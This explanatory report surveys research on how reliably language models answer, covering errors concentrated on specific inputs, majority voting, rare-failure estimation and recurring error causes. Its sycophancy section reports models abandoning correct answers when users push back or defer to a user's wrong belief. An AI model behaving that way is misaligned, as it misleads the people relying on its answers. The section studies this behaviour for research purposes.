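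Within the finished test, how easy a question was for people did not reliably predict how easy it was for models. Models got 89% of the original questions right when all four people had solved them, and 93% when one person had failed. This comparison covers a narrow range of difficulty, because the selection had already removed the questions that people found hardest. Zhou and colleagues tested older models on a much wider range of questions, and those models did make more errors as questions became harder for people.

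### Would people get 16 answers right in a row?

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how consistent people are. Each person answered a question once and never saw its variants, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 92.4%.

If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on every attempt, and errors were independent, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 0.908^16, or about 21%. This only illustrates what such a score might be. Errors probably aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands a question the first time may well misunderstand it again.

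If people always repeated their first answer to each question, only the four different questions would matter, and the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 0.908^4, or about 68%. It would be higher still if people tended to get whole families right or wrong. But it couldn't exceed 90.8%, because nobody can get all 16 right more often than they get the first one right.

If the variants are as easy for people as the originals, Astra's 92.4% is slightly above the highest average score that people like these volunteers could achieve. The difference is too small to be sure of, because Astra's score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. People could score higher or lower than Fable 5.2's 73.7%, depending on how often they repeat their mistakes. People do vary from one attempt to the next, as the Massachusetts radiologists did when they disagreed with their own earlier reports.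 But people who had more than a minute and a reason to check their work would probably make fewer mistakes than these volunteers.

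## Are the remaining errors random or tied to particular inputs?

Models make both random errors and errors tied to particular inputs, but the errors that persist across repeated attempts tend to come from a small number of inputs. The most detailed evidence comes from school math problems, because researchers can change one name or number at a time and see which changes make a model fail. In the clearest cases, a single number accounted for more than 80% of a small model's failures on one type of problem.

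### The same problem with different numbers

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that developers long used to compare models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. In another version, they added a remark that didn't affect the answer.

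| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

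Most models scored lower with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training text instead of reasoning.

Later work weakens part of this evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all small and none recent. They accounted for the 50 versions of each question not being independent evidence, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. Once they adjusted for that, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Larger numbers had no significant effect when the models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

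The 2024 results also suggest that errors are tied to particular templates. Gemma2-9B's score varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of 100 questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if the model had been equally likely to fail on every question, chance alone would have given its scores a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the actual figure was 3. All 25 models varied less than they would have if every question had been equally hard for them. The likely reason is that each model nearly always solved some templates and often failed others, whatever the names and numbers.

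The newest model in that study, o1-preview, is long out of date, and later models solve much harder problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got perfect scores on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. But a model with a perfect score on a short contest may still fail in rare cases when a problem uses particular numbers, and finding such failures takes far more questions.

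### What a majority vote removes

One way to separate random errors from systematic ones is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each of three independent attempts has a 10% chance of failing, and failed attempts all give the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two attempts fail (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%), which happens 2.8% of the time.

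On an input where each attempt fails 90% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%, of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors on inputs that a model usually gets right and increases them on inputs that it usually gets wrong.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 inputs. Each attempt has a 10% chance of failing on 990 of them and a 90% chance on the other 10.

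| Attempts per input | Expected failures on the 990 inputs | Expected failures on the 10 inputs | Share of failures from the 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 3 | 28 | 10 | 26% |
| 15 | fewer than 0.1 | 10 | over 99% |

The errors look almost entirely random when the model attempts each input once. If the same model makes 15 attempts per input, nearly all the remaining errors come from the 10 difficult inputs.

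### One fraction and most of the failures

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to nine templates based on GSM8K, with about 100,000 versions of each. It tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A model failed on an input if the majority vote among its attempts was wrong or tied. Votes used up to 16 attempts for Qwen and Gemini and up to 24 for gpt-oss.

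In three cases, one value in the question accounted for most of the failures. The last column shows what that value's share would have been if the failures had been spread evenly.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water mixed in a given ratio | 1 part water | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Blue golf balls as a fraction of all golf balls | 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
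| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvested from a field | 35 units of land | 81% | 11% |

In one version of the golf ball problem, Jamie juggles 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. That makes 84 × 2/7, or 24, blue golf balls, but gpt-oss answered 12. It was generally reliable with other fractions. Changing the names, drinks and places made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that models are more sensitive to numbers.

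Kim and colleagues used total variation distance to measure how concentrated the failures were. Here it is the share of failures that would have to move to other values for every value to have the same number. A distance of 0 means the failures are spread evenly. The fruit problem has nine possible amounts of land, so if all the failures involve one amount, eight-ninths of them would have to move, and the distance is 0.889. With the largest vote, Gemini's distance was 0.889 for the amount of land and 0.983 for the number of fruits per unit of land, which is also the highest possible. Together these figures imply that every remaining failure involved the same multiplication, 35 × 43.

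Of the 27 combinations of model and template, 17 had enough failures to analyze. In 11 of these, the most uneven part of the question had a distance above 0.75. Failures were most scattered for Gemini on a long problem about popcorn, where the distance was 0.21 and no single value stood out. When failures are rare, chance alone can produce a high distance. If 20 failures fell at random among 70 possible values, most values would have none, and the distance would be about 0.75. But chance can't plausibly explain the case where one fraction out of 31 accounted for 82% of the failures.

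The definition of failure also affects these percentages. Because a vote removes most random errors, the failures that remain are bound to be more concentrated than a model's single wrong answers. Kim and colleagues don't give failure rates for single attempts, but they do compare smaller and larger votes:

| | Failure rate, smallest vote | Failure rate, largest vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.295% (4 attempts) | 0.020% (16 attempts) |
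| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.440% (4 attempts) | 0.308% (16 attempts) |
| gpt-oss, golf balls | 0.142% (8 attempts) | 0.034% (24 attempts) |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.870% (4 attempts) | 0.095% (16 attempts) |

Giving Qwen more attempts removed over 90% of its failures on the sugar problem but less than a third of its failures on the fruit problem. Whether errors are mostly random therefore depends on the problem, even for the same model. One of the errors that persisted was in calculating 15 × 47. The correct answer is 705, but Qwen got 655 or 695 in most of its published attempts.

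With the largest votes, the failure rate was below 0.2% in 19 of the 27 combinations, which is better than the 0.2% to 0.5% that Panko gives for mechanical actions such as typing. However, a vote among 16 or 24 attempts is more like the work of a large team than that of one typist. Four combinations failed more than 1% of the time, with a highest rate of 7.2%, so it is wrong to describe all the error rates as "well below 1%".

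These are small models doing simple arithmetic, and a calculator would prevent many of the mistakes. The largest models may fail on different inputs or much less often, but concentrated errors aren't limited to small models. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores imply that most of its wrong answers came from 11 questions that it failed every time.

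### Why rare errors are expensive to measure

A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 errors per million questions, while one that is right 99.999% of the time makes 10. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 questions, so the first model would make about one error on it and the second would probably make none. That difference is too small to tell the models apart.

If a model's true error rate is p and someone tests it on n randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of the measured rate is

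√(p(1 − p)/n)

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, or 10% of the rate, requires about ten million trials. That many trials would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 random events typically varies by about 10. If each trial is a vote among 16 attempts, the model has to write 160 million answers.

It takes fewer trials to show only that the error rate is below one in 100,000. About 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence. If there were one failure, the tester would need more trials.

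Kim and colleagues reduced the number of trials with the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for estimating the probability of rare events. It works like this:

1. Draw a batch of inputs in which every value is equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Among the failures, work out how often each value appears.
3. Make the values that appear often in failures more likely in the next batch. Kim and colleagues moved each probability a tenth of the way toward its share of the failures, and did this ten times.
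4. Mix in some evenly drawn inputs, so that no part of the range goes untested.
5. When calculating the error rate, give less weight to failures on inputs that the method chose more often than even sampling would have.

The last step keeps the estimate from being too high. In the golf ball problem, 2/7 would appear in about 3% of the questions at first. If it accounted for 82% of the failures in every batch, it would appear in about half the questions after ten rounds and the mixing step. That is 15 times as often as in even sampling, so, ignoring the other values in the question, each failure involving 2/7 would count as one-fifteenth of a failure.

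The savings depend on how concentrated the failures are. The paper's headline figure is for Gemini on the fruit problem, where the method needed 156 times fewer trials than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. But with the largest votes and the same settings, the median saving across the 17 combinations was only a factor of about 4.6, and there was no saving for Gemini on the popcorn problem.

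Even with a 4.6-fold saving, estimating an error rate of one in 100,000 would take more than two million trials. The method also adjusts the probability of each value separately, so it may be slow to find failures that depend on an unusual combination of values. And it can only learn from failures that appear in its samples.

More precise estimates of failure rates reveal differences between models that ordinary tests miss. On a problem about the length of a whale or other sea animal, with each answer chosen by a vote among 16 attempts, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of inputs, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss.

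In ten of the 27 combinations, the larger votes produced no failures. Kim and colleagues put the error rate there below 0.00053%, which would meet the five-nines standard. But to save computing time, they simulated the votes by drawing repeatedly from between 16 and 40 stored answers per input instead of running a million fresh trials.

### Does a short list of error types cover most failures?

Knowing that gpt-oss fails on the fraction 2/7 helps only with that fraction. A list of general error types would be more useful if it were short enough to work through and covered most of the model's errors.

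Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, tried to build one from 7,049 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 sets of tasks. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each wrong answer with the reference answer and with correct answers from other models where these were available. It named the first major mistake and then sorted the names into categories. The final list has 17 categories, of which the five largest cover 54% of the failures and the ten largest cover 84%:

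| Error type | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Leaving out something required | 15.6% |
| Misunderstanding the instructions | 11.5% |
| Faulty logic | 9.1% |
| Misidentifying something | 9.0% |
| Wrong calculation | 8.5% |

The list is short partly because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allowed at most 25 categories. The categories are also broad. For example, when someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient but not the inactive ones, and this counted as leaving out something required. An unfinished proof could fall into the same category, though the two answers have little else in common.

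The sorting is also imprecise. When the researchers reworded their instructions and compared 100 pairs of results by hand, the errors identified were different in a quarter of the pairs. The share of each type of error depends on the tasks. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, faulty logic accounted for 35% of failures and wrong calculations for 22%.

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) use results like these to argue that a limited list of failure types can work, but only for a fixed use. Across all possible tasks, they say, new kinds of failure can keep appearing indefinitely. But if a company uses a model only to review one kind of contract, with the same documents, tools and standards each time, they expect the model's failures to fall into a few recurring types. They suggest starting with about 50 targeted fixes.

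Arbuzov and colleagues' model assumes that the number of failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the rate they use for planning, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many. But they calculate that rate from the final counts in published lists such as ErrorAtlas, where the researchers had limited the number of categories. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has examined failures one at a time and published how often a new type appears. Without that data, a short list may only show that the researchers used broad categories.

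Some of their other evidence has the same problem. They cite a study of programming tasks in which two error messages, AssertionError and NameError, accounted for 86% of failures. But an AssertionError usually means only that the program gave a wrong result when tested, so hundreds of different mistakes can produce the same message.

A broad error type can still be useful if one fix works for everything in it. Wrong calculations are the best example. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, having a model write Python code for a computer to run raised the score on a set of math problems with large numbers from 20.1% to 61.5%. The remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem rather than from arithmetic. A tool like this can prevent failures on 2/7, 35 × 43 and 15 × 47 without anyone having to find them first. A single fix is harder to see for leaving out something required, the largest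 category in ErrorAtlas. Software can detect an empty field in a form, but it can't detect that a list of ingredients is incomplete unless it already has the full list.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about 50 fixes. On a fixed set of tasks, a few broad types probably cover most failures, and some of those types have a good general remedy. We don't know how many separate fixes the rest would need.

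### Mistakes in the tests themselves

A wrong reference answer can look like a systematic error. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 reference answers in a test are wrong. A model that never makes a mistake would "fail" the same 20 questions and score 98% every time, and voting wouldn't change its score. Other good models would fail those questions too. As models improve, wrong reference answers make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

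In 2024, Joshua Vendrow and others built "platinum" benchmarks, which are existing tests with the faulty questions corrected or removed. Kim and colleagues cite the result for the corrected GSM8K, where OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort still got about 0.1% of the questions wrong. This suggests that faults in the test did not cause all of the remaining errors. But 0.1% of a test set the size of GSM8K's is only one or two questions, too few to show whether the errors follow a pattern.

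Templates partly avoid the problem, because a formula calculates the answer to every version. If a template is poorly worded, however, the fault appears in all 100,000 versions. The sugar problem gives the total of "teaspoons of sugar and cups of water", which adds two different units. In one version the ratio is 15 to 1, the total is 736, and the expected answer is 690. In three of the four published attempts, Qwen converted each cup of water into 16 teaspoons and answered 360. That conversion is wrong, since a US cup holds 48 teaspoons, but the odd wording gives a reason to convert. Some of Qwen's failures on this problem may therefore be due to the question. The wrong multiplications, such as 84 × 2/7 = 12, are clearly the models' own errors.

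## What causes the same errors to recur?

Many recurring errors come from how models learn or from the form in which they receive text and pictures. Researchers have studied six causes in detail: a tendency toward common answers, recall of familiar puzzles, text that arrives in chunks, facts learned in only one direction, poor reading of images, and deference to users. Reasoning before answering has removed most of the cipher and letter mistakes typical of older models. It has helped much less with images, and it doesn't clearly prevent errors when a user suggests a wrong answer.

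### A pull toward common answers

In a shift cipher, the sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the reader shifts back to decode it. With a shift of 2, "Stay here" becomes "Uvca jgtg". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 messages to decode. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which should be no harder than the other two.

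McCoy and colleagues attribute this to what GPT-4 had learned to predict. Text on the internet mostly uses three shifts. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of those shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Frequency doesn't explain everything, though, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

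Other simple tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Sorting numbers was a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%.

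How common the answer is also matters. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A cipher has one right answer, so this shouldn't make a difference. It does because a model learns probabilities rather than a fixed procedure. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sentence is the right answer:

P(sentence | message) ∝ P(message | sentence) × P(sentence)

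The first factor on the right measures how well the sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the sentence is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for all others, so the second has no effect. Suppose a model shifts letters imprecisely, and gives a fit of 0.9 to the right but unusual sentence and 0.01 to a fluent but wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common, the model favors it by 10 to 0.9 when the two factors are multiplied.

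An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) looks like this kind of error. GPT-4o had to decode the made-up words "udnler coptzh" by shifting each letter back three places, and it answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct. The first should be "rakibo", but GPT-4o got only the first two letters right before completing a real English word.

The large gap between common and rare versions of these tasks did not last. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It formed acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time from second letters and 100% of the time from first letters, though it wrote far more reasoning for second letters. But a gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better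 at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

Reasoning probably helps because it replaces one unusual step with many ordinary ones. For example, a model that has written out which letter stands for which can decode a message one letter at a time. Newer models depend heavily on reasoning. In Humanity's First Exam, the test by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in only 8% of question families without reasoning, and in 45% at high reasoning effort. Low effort was enough for about three-quarters of that improvement. These results show that reasoning prevents errors, but the questions cover many abilities and don't compare common and rare versions of a task, so the results don't show whether the remaining errors still lean toward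 common answers.

### Answering the familiar version of a puzzle

In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish, and take one each. This works because there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. The grandfather's son is both a father and a son.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the three fish to four in the riddle about two fathers and two sons. The altered version has no trick, because four people can take one fish each. The original answer, "a grandfather, a father and a son", now leaves one fish over.

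The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way. They asked nine models each original and altered riddle ten times, and gave 100 people six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40% of a riddle's original text, the models could continue it almost word for word for as many as 43% of the riddles. If a model had memorized a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

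The comparison with people is less informative than it looks because Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The people in the results therefore had no memorized answer to mislead them. A fairer test would use people who knew the original riddles well.

The models also answered without extended reasoning, and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer current. The 50.7% average is therefore a poor guide to how often today's models would fail at their usual settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, and its score fell least on the altered riddles.

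Studies of altered puzzles can also exaggerate the problem through their choice of questions. The puzzle-writing instructions in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) included checking that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer. In one case, Gemini answered 10 both to a well-known puzzle about 100 lockers and to a version with a trivial solution. Questions chosen this way can show that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs.

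The fault has become less common, but it still caused a small share of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. It can also matter outside riddles. When De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in their maintenance questions, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the answer to the original question, so a technician who relied on it would have looked for the wrong problem.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

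Models receive text as tokens, not letters. The word "strawberry" might reach a model as "straw" and "berry", each represented by a number that doesn't reveal its spelling. In 2024, users widely shared examples of chatbots claiming that the word contains two r's, when it has three.

Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter appears in a text is the sum of its counts in the separate tokens. "Straw" has one r and "berry" has two, so "strawberry" has three. A model has a finite vocabulary, so it could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them up. This is hard because the model has to learn each token's spelling from text that seldom states it.

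*CharBench* (2025) tested how much the splitting of words into tokens affects models' ability to count letters or find their positions in English text. Models averaged 50.3% accuracy. On the counting tasks, accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split. The errors therefore come partly from tokens hiding a word's spelling and partly from difficulty keeping count.

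Small models sometimes don't seem to count letters at all. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several open models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma and Qwen models gave the same number, usually 1, for nearly every word. This resembles the pull toward common answers, since most letters in a short word appear only once.

A correct answer about "strawberry" is now poor evidence that developers have fixed the general weakness, because people have discussed the question so much online that a newer model may have learned the answer from its training text. New questions are a better test. Some of Kelly and colleagues' "math and symbols" questions involve individual letters, and GPT-6.2 Astra's near-perfect score on the set suggests that the improvement goes well beyond one word.

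But Astra needed high reasoning effort to reach that score, and some small, fast models did badly on the same questions even at high effort. GPT-6 Luna scored 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 47%. These two and three similar models produced 111 of the 132 failures in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure.

Reasoning probably helps models count letters largely because it lets them spell the word out. Once a model has written "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", each letter is usually a separate token that it can count. A short computer program could also count the letters. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues suggested adding such programs to models, because a program's result doesn't depend on how likely the answer is.

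### Facts learned in one direction

A model can correctly name someone's mother and still be unable to name that mother's child. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this fault in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their test, GPT-4 named celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time. When they asked it to name the famous child of each parent it had gotten right, it was correct only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son.

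A model may name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because training teaches it to predict later words from earlier ones. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches it to produce her name after his, but not his after hers, and web pages about celebrities rarely mention their parents first.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model whose weights can be pictured as a table, with one block linking each child to a parent and another linking each parent to a child. Training only on sentences that go from child to parent fills the first block and leaves the second at zero, so when the model is asked to name a parent's child, it gives the right answer the same score as every wrong one.

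The problem largely disappears if the fact is in the prompt, because the model can then copy either name from the text instead of retrieving the fact from its weights. Supplying a document or having the model run a web search can therefore avoid the problem.

Developers can also change the training, for example by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict the first name from the second. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two forms of this method on four sets of reversal tests. The method worked only if the model was explicitly trained to predict the name that normally comes first. The models also seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact that they could use either way. If so, the training repairs the facts it covers, but a new fact learned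 in only one direction would still be missing in the other.

A model is sometimes right not to reverse a statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the reversed question has to follow from the original fact. For example, "Every oak is a tree" doesn't imply that every tree is an oak.

The 79% and 33% figures are for GPT-4 in 2023, not current models. Today's frontier models can probably name more celebrities from their parents' names, because they have learned from more text and can often search the web. But the explanation still applies to any model that learns a fact only by predicting the next word, so the gap is most likely to remain for obscure facts that people usually state in only one order.

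### Why pictures are hard to read

To combine a picture with text, the software typically cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model's vision encoder relates the patches to one another, and the language model then processes the result alongside the text tokens.

Counting is hard for a model that receives an image as patches, because an object rarely fits into one patch. To count the keys on a ring, the model has to work out which patches belong to the same key, and overlapping keys share patches. To tell which way an arrow points, it has to combine several patches. Captions probably give models little practice at either task, since "keys on a table" could describe five keys or six.

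An early test called BlindTest asked models simple questions about shapes and lines, such as whether two circles overlap. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models averaged 58% in 2024. The models counted better when objects were farther apart.

Vo and colleagues showed that a model's expectations can also override what is in a picture. They altered images of familiar things, adding a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Then they asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs or stripes. The models were right about every unaltered image, but averaged 17% on the altered ones and 1% on the altered birds. About 76% of all their answers to the altered images matched the familiar version, such as two legs for a bird.

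A model can answer "two" for any bird without looking at its legs, so the perfect score on ordinary images doesn't prove that the models could count. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, presumably because there was less to remind the models of the familiar object. This is better evidence that expectations play a role in the errors. More reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but accuracy fell when the models reasoned for even longer. All five models are now out of date.

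Other experiments suggest that a model may take in the right information from a picture and still fail to turn it into a number. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on pictures of Go boards with up to 49 black stones. The model counted characters in text perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on the boards fell almost to zero from 50 stones upward. The image part of the model still represented the larger quantities well, but that information faded as it passed through the layers that produce text.

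Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, reached a similar conclusion about seven existing models. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, improved accuracy by up to 21%. Developers may be able to reduce such errors without improving how the model perceives images.

Some tasks remain much harder, particularly those that require looking back and forth across an image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 such questions in July 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, with 9 right (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got 3 (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1%. Every model failed all five questions that involved counting tangled loops, while the people got them all right. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five questions per task and three human participants, but the gap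 is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, and their newer ones read images much better. These are 16-attempt scores on the vision questions in Kelly and colleagues' test:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 73.9% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 30.5% | 62.4% |

Extra reasoning had little effect on these questions, so most of the improvement between versions probably came from better training on images. The two tests use different questions, so this improvement doesn't mean the newer models could count tangled loops.

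### Giving way to a user's mistake

A model may also give a wrong answer because the user believes it, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user expresses a belief or a view of themselves, the model moves toward it, and the answer becomes less accurate or leaves out a needed correction. Sympathizing with someone who is upset is not sycophantic if the facts in the answer stay the same.

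Even a challenge without any argument can change a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, who replied "are you sure?" to ten models on seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average. Changing a wrong answer is useful, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" changes (right to wrong) from "progressive" ones (wrong to right).

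Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then changes 46% of its answers, regardless of whether they were right. It loses about 37 correct answers and can gain at most 9, so it finishes with no more than 52. A model that starts out more accurate loses more by changing its answers at random.

The usual explanation for recurring errors is training on human approval. After pretraining, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If a rater has a false belief, or can't check a claim, the answer that agrees with them may look better than the one that corrects them. Over many comparisons, this teaches the language model that agreement earns a higher score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* credits Mrinank Sharma and colleagues with tracing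 changed answers to this kind of reward.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* disputes that training on approval is the main cause of sycophancy. It measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, including in base models, which have had no training on approval. Any sycophancy they show must come from elsewhere, such as conversations in their training text.

Models may also treat any claim in the prompt as evidence, whoever makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes two ways to distinguish this from approval-seeking, using models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Researchers can attribute the same false claim to someone other than the user, or hide the model's answer from the user. A model that only seeks approval should stop agreeing with the claim when the user can't see its answer, while one that treats the claim as evidence should behave the same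 whether or not the user can see it.

Developers need to change what they reward if models are seeking approval, but if models are too easily persuaded, the models need to get better at checking arguments.

Recent results suggest that persuasion is at least part of the problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of adding a wrong answer to each problem as the user's opinion, along with a reason. The most damaging lowered accuracy by an average of 34% from its usual level, compared with 11% and 7% for the others. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without a suggestion, but did much worse when another model had written a misleading justification. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. A model that follows a convincing but faulty argument may simply have failed to find the mistake.

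Sycophancy has also appeared in a new form now that chatbots can remember earlier conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) gave models objective questions along with stored notes about the user's strong opinions or claimed expertise. The user didn't mention those views in the question or pressure the model, but models sometimes still repeated the user's bias or deferred to a claimed expert who was clearly wrong.

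The 46% figure comes from models that are several years old, so it doesn't show how often current frontier models give way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that measured rates also change substantially when users phrase their input as a question instead of an assertion. This is a reason to ask "What is the capital of Australia?" before telling the model that you think it's Sydney.

### Will these faults keep returning?

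The recurring errors may follow from learning by prediction, in which case they will keep appearing in new forms as developers fix the old ones. They may instead be ordinary defects, which better training, tools and reasoning will gradually remove.

Fixing individual examples doesn't refute the first interpretation, because McCoy and colleagues never claimed that models couldn't do these tasks, only that some tasks are harder for models than others. They make this argument in the journal version of their study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). The same patterns appeared in Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. A rare task can still take more work even when a model almost always gets it right, as happened with o1-preview.

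The interpretation also helps predict where models will fail. It explains why a model would count four legs on a five-legged dog, look for a trick in an altered riddle, or decode "udnler" as "ranker", since the wrong answer in each case is more familiar than the right one.

But learning by prediction doesn't explain every recurring error. Developers choose to present text and images to a model as tokens and patches, and they can change this. Approval training comes after pretraining and can independently reward the wrong thing. Many current errors also don't lean toward a familiar answer. In Kelly and colleagues' test, about 40% of the questions that models failed were near misses, and a near miss such as counting 11 keys instead of 12 isn't a more familiar answer.

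The rate of improvement favors the second interpretation. Claude Fable's score on vision questions doubled between two versions, although both were presumably trained partly by prediction. These models had not yet reached any limits that prediction imposes. Failures on letters and rare tasks fell even faster once models could reason.

The evidence best supports a combination of the two. Developers can remove most known errors, but a model that answers quickly or meets an unfamiliar variation may still fall back on what is common. Reasoning seems to hide this tendency more than remove it, since accuracy falls sharply at low reasoning effort.

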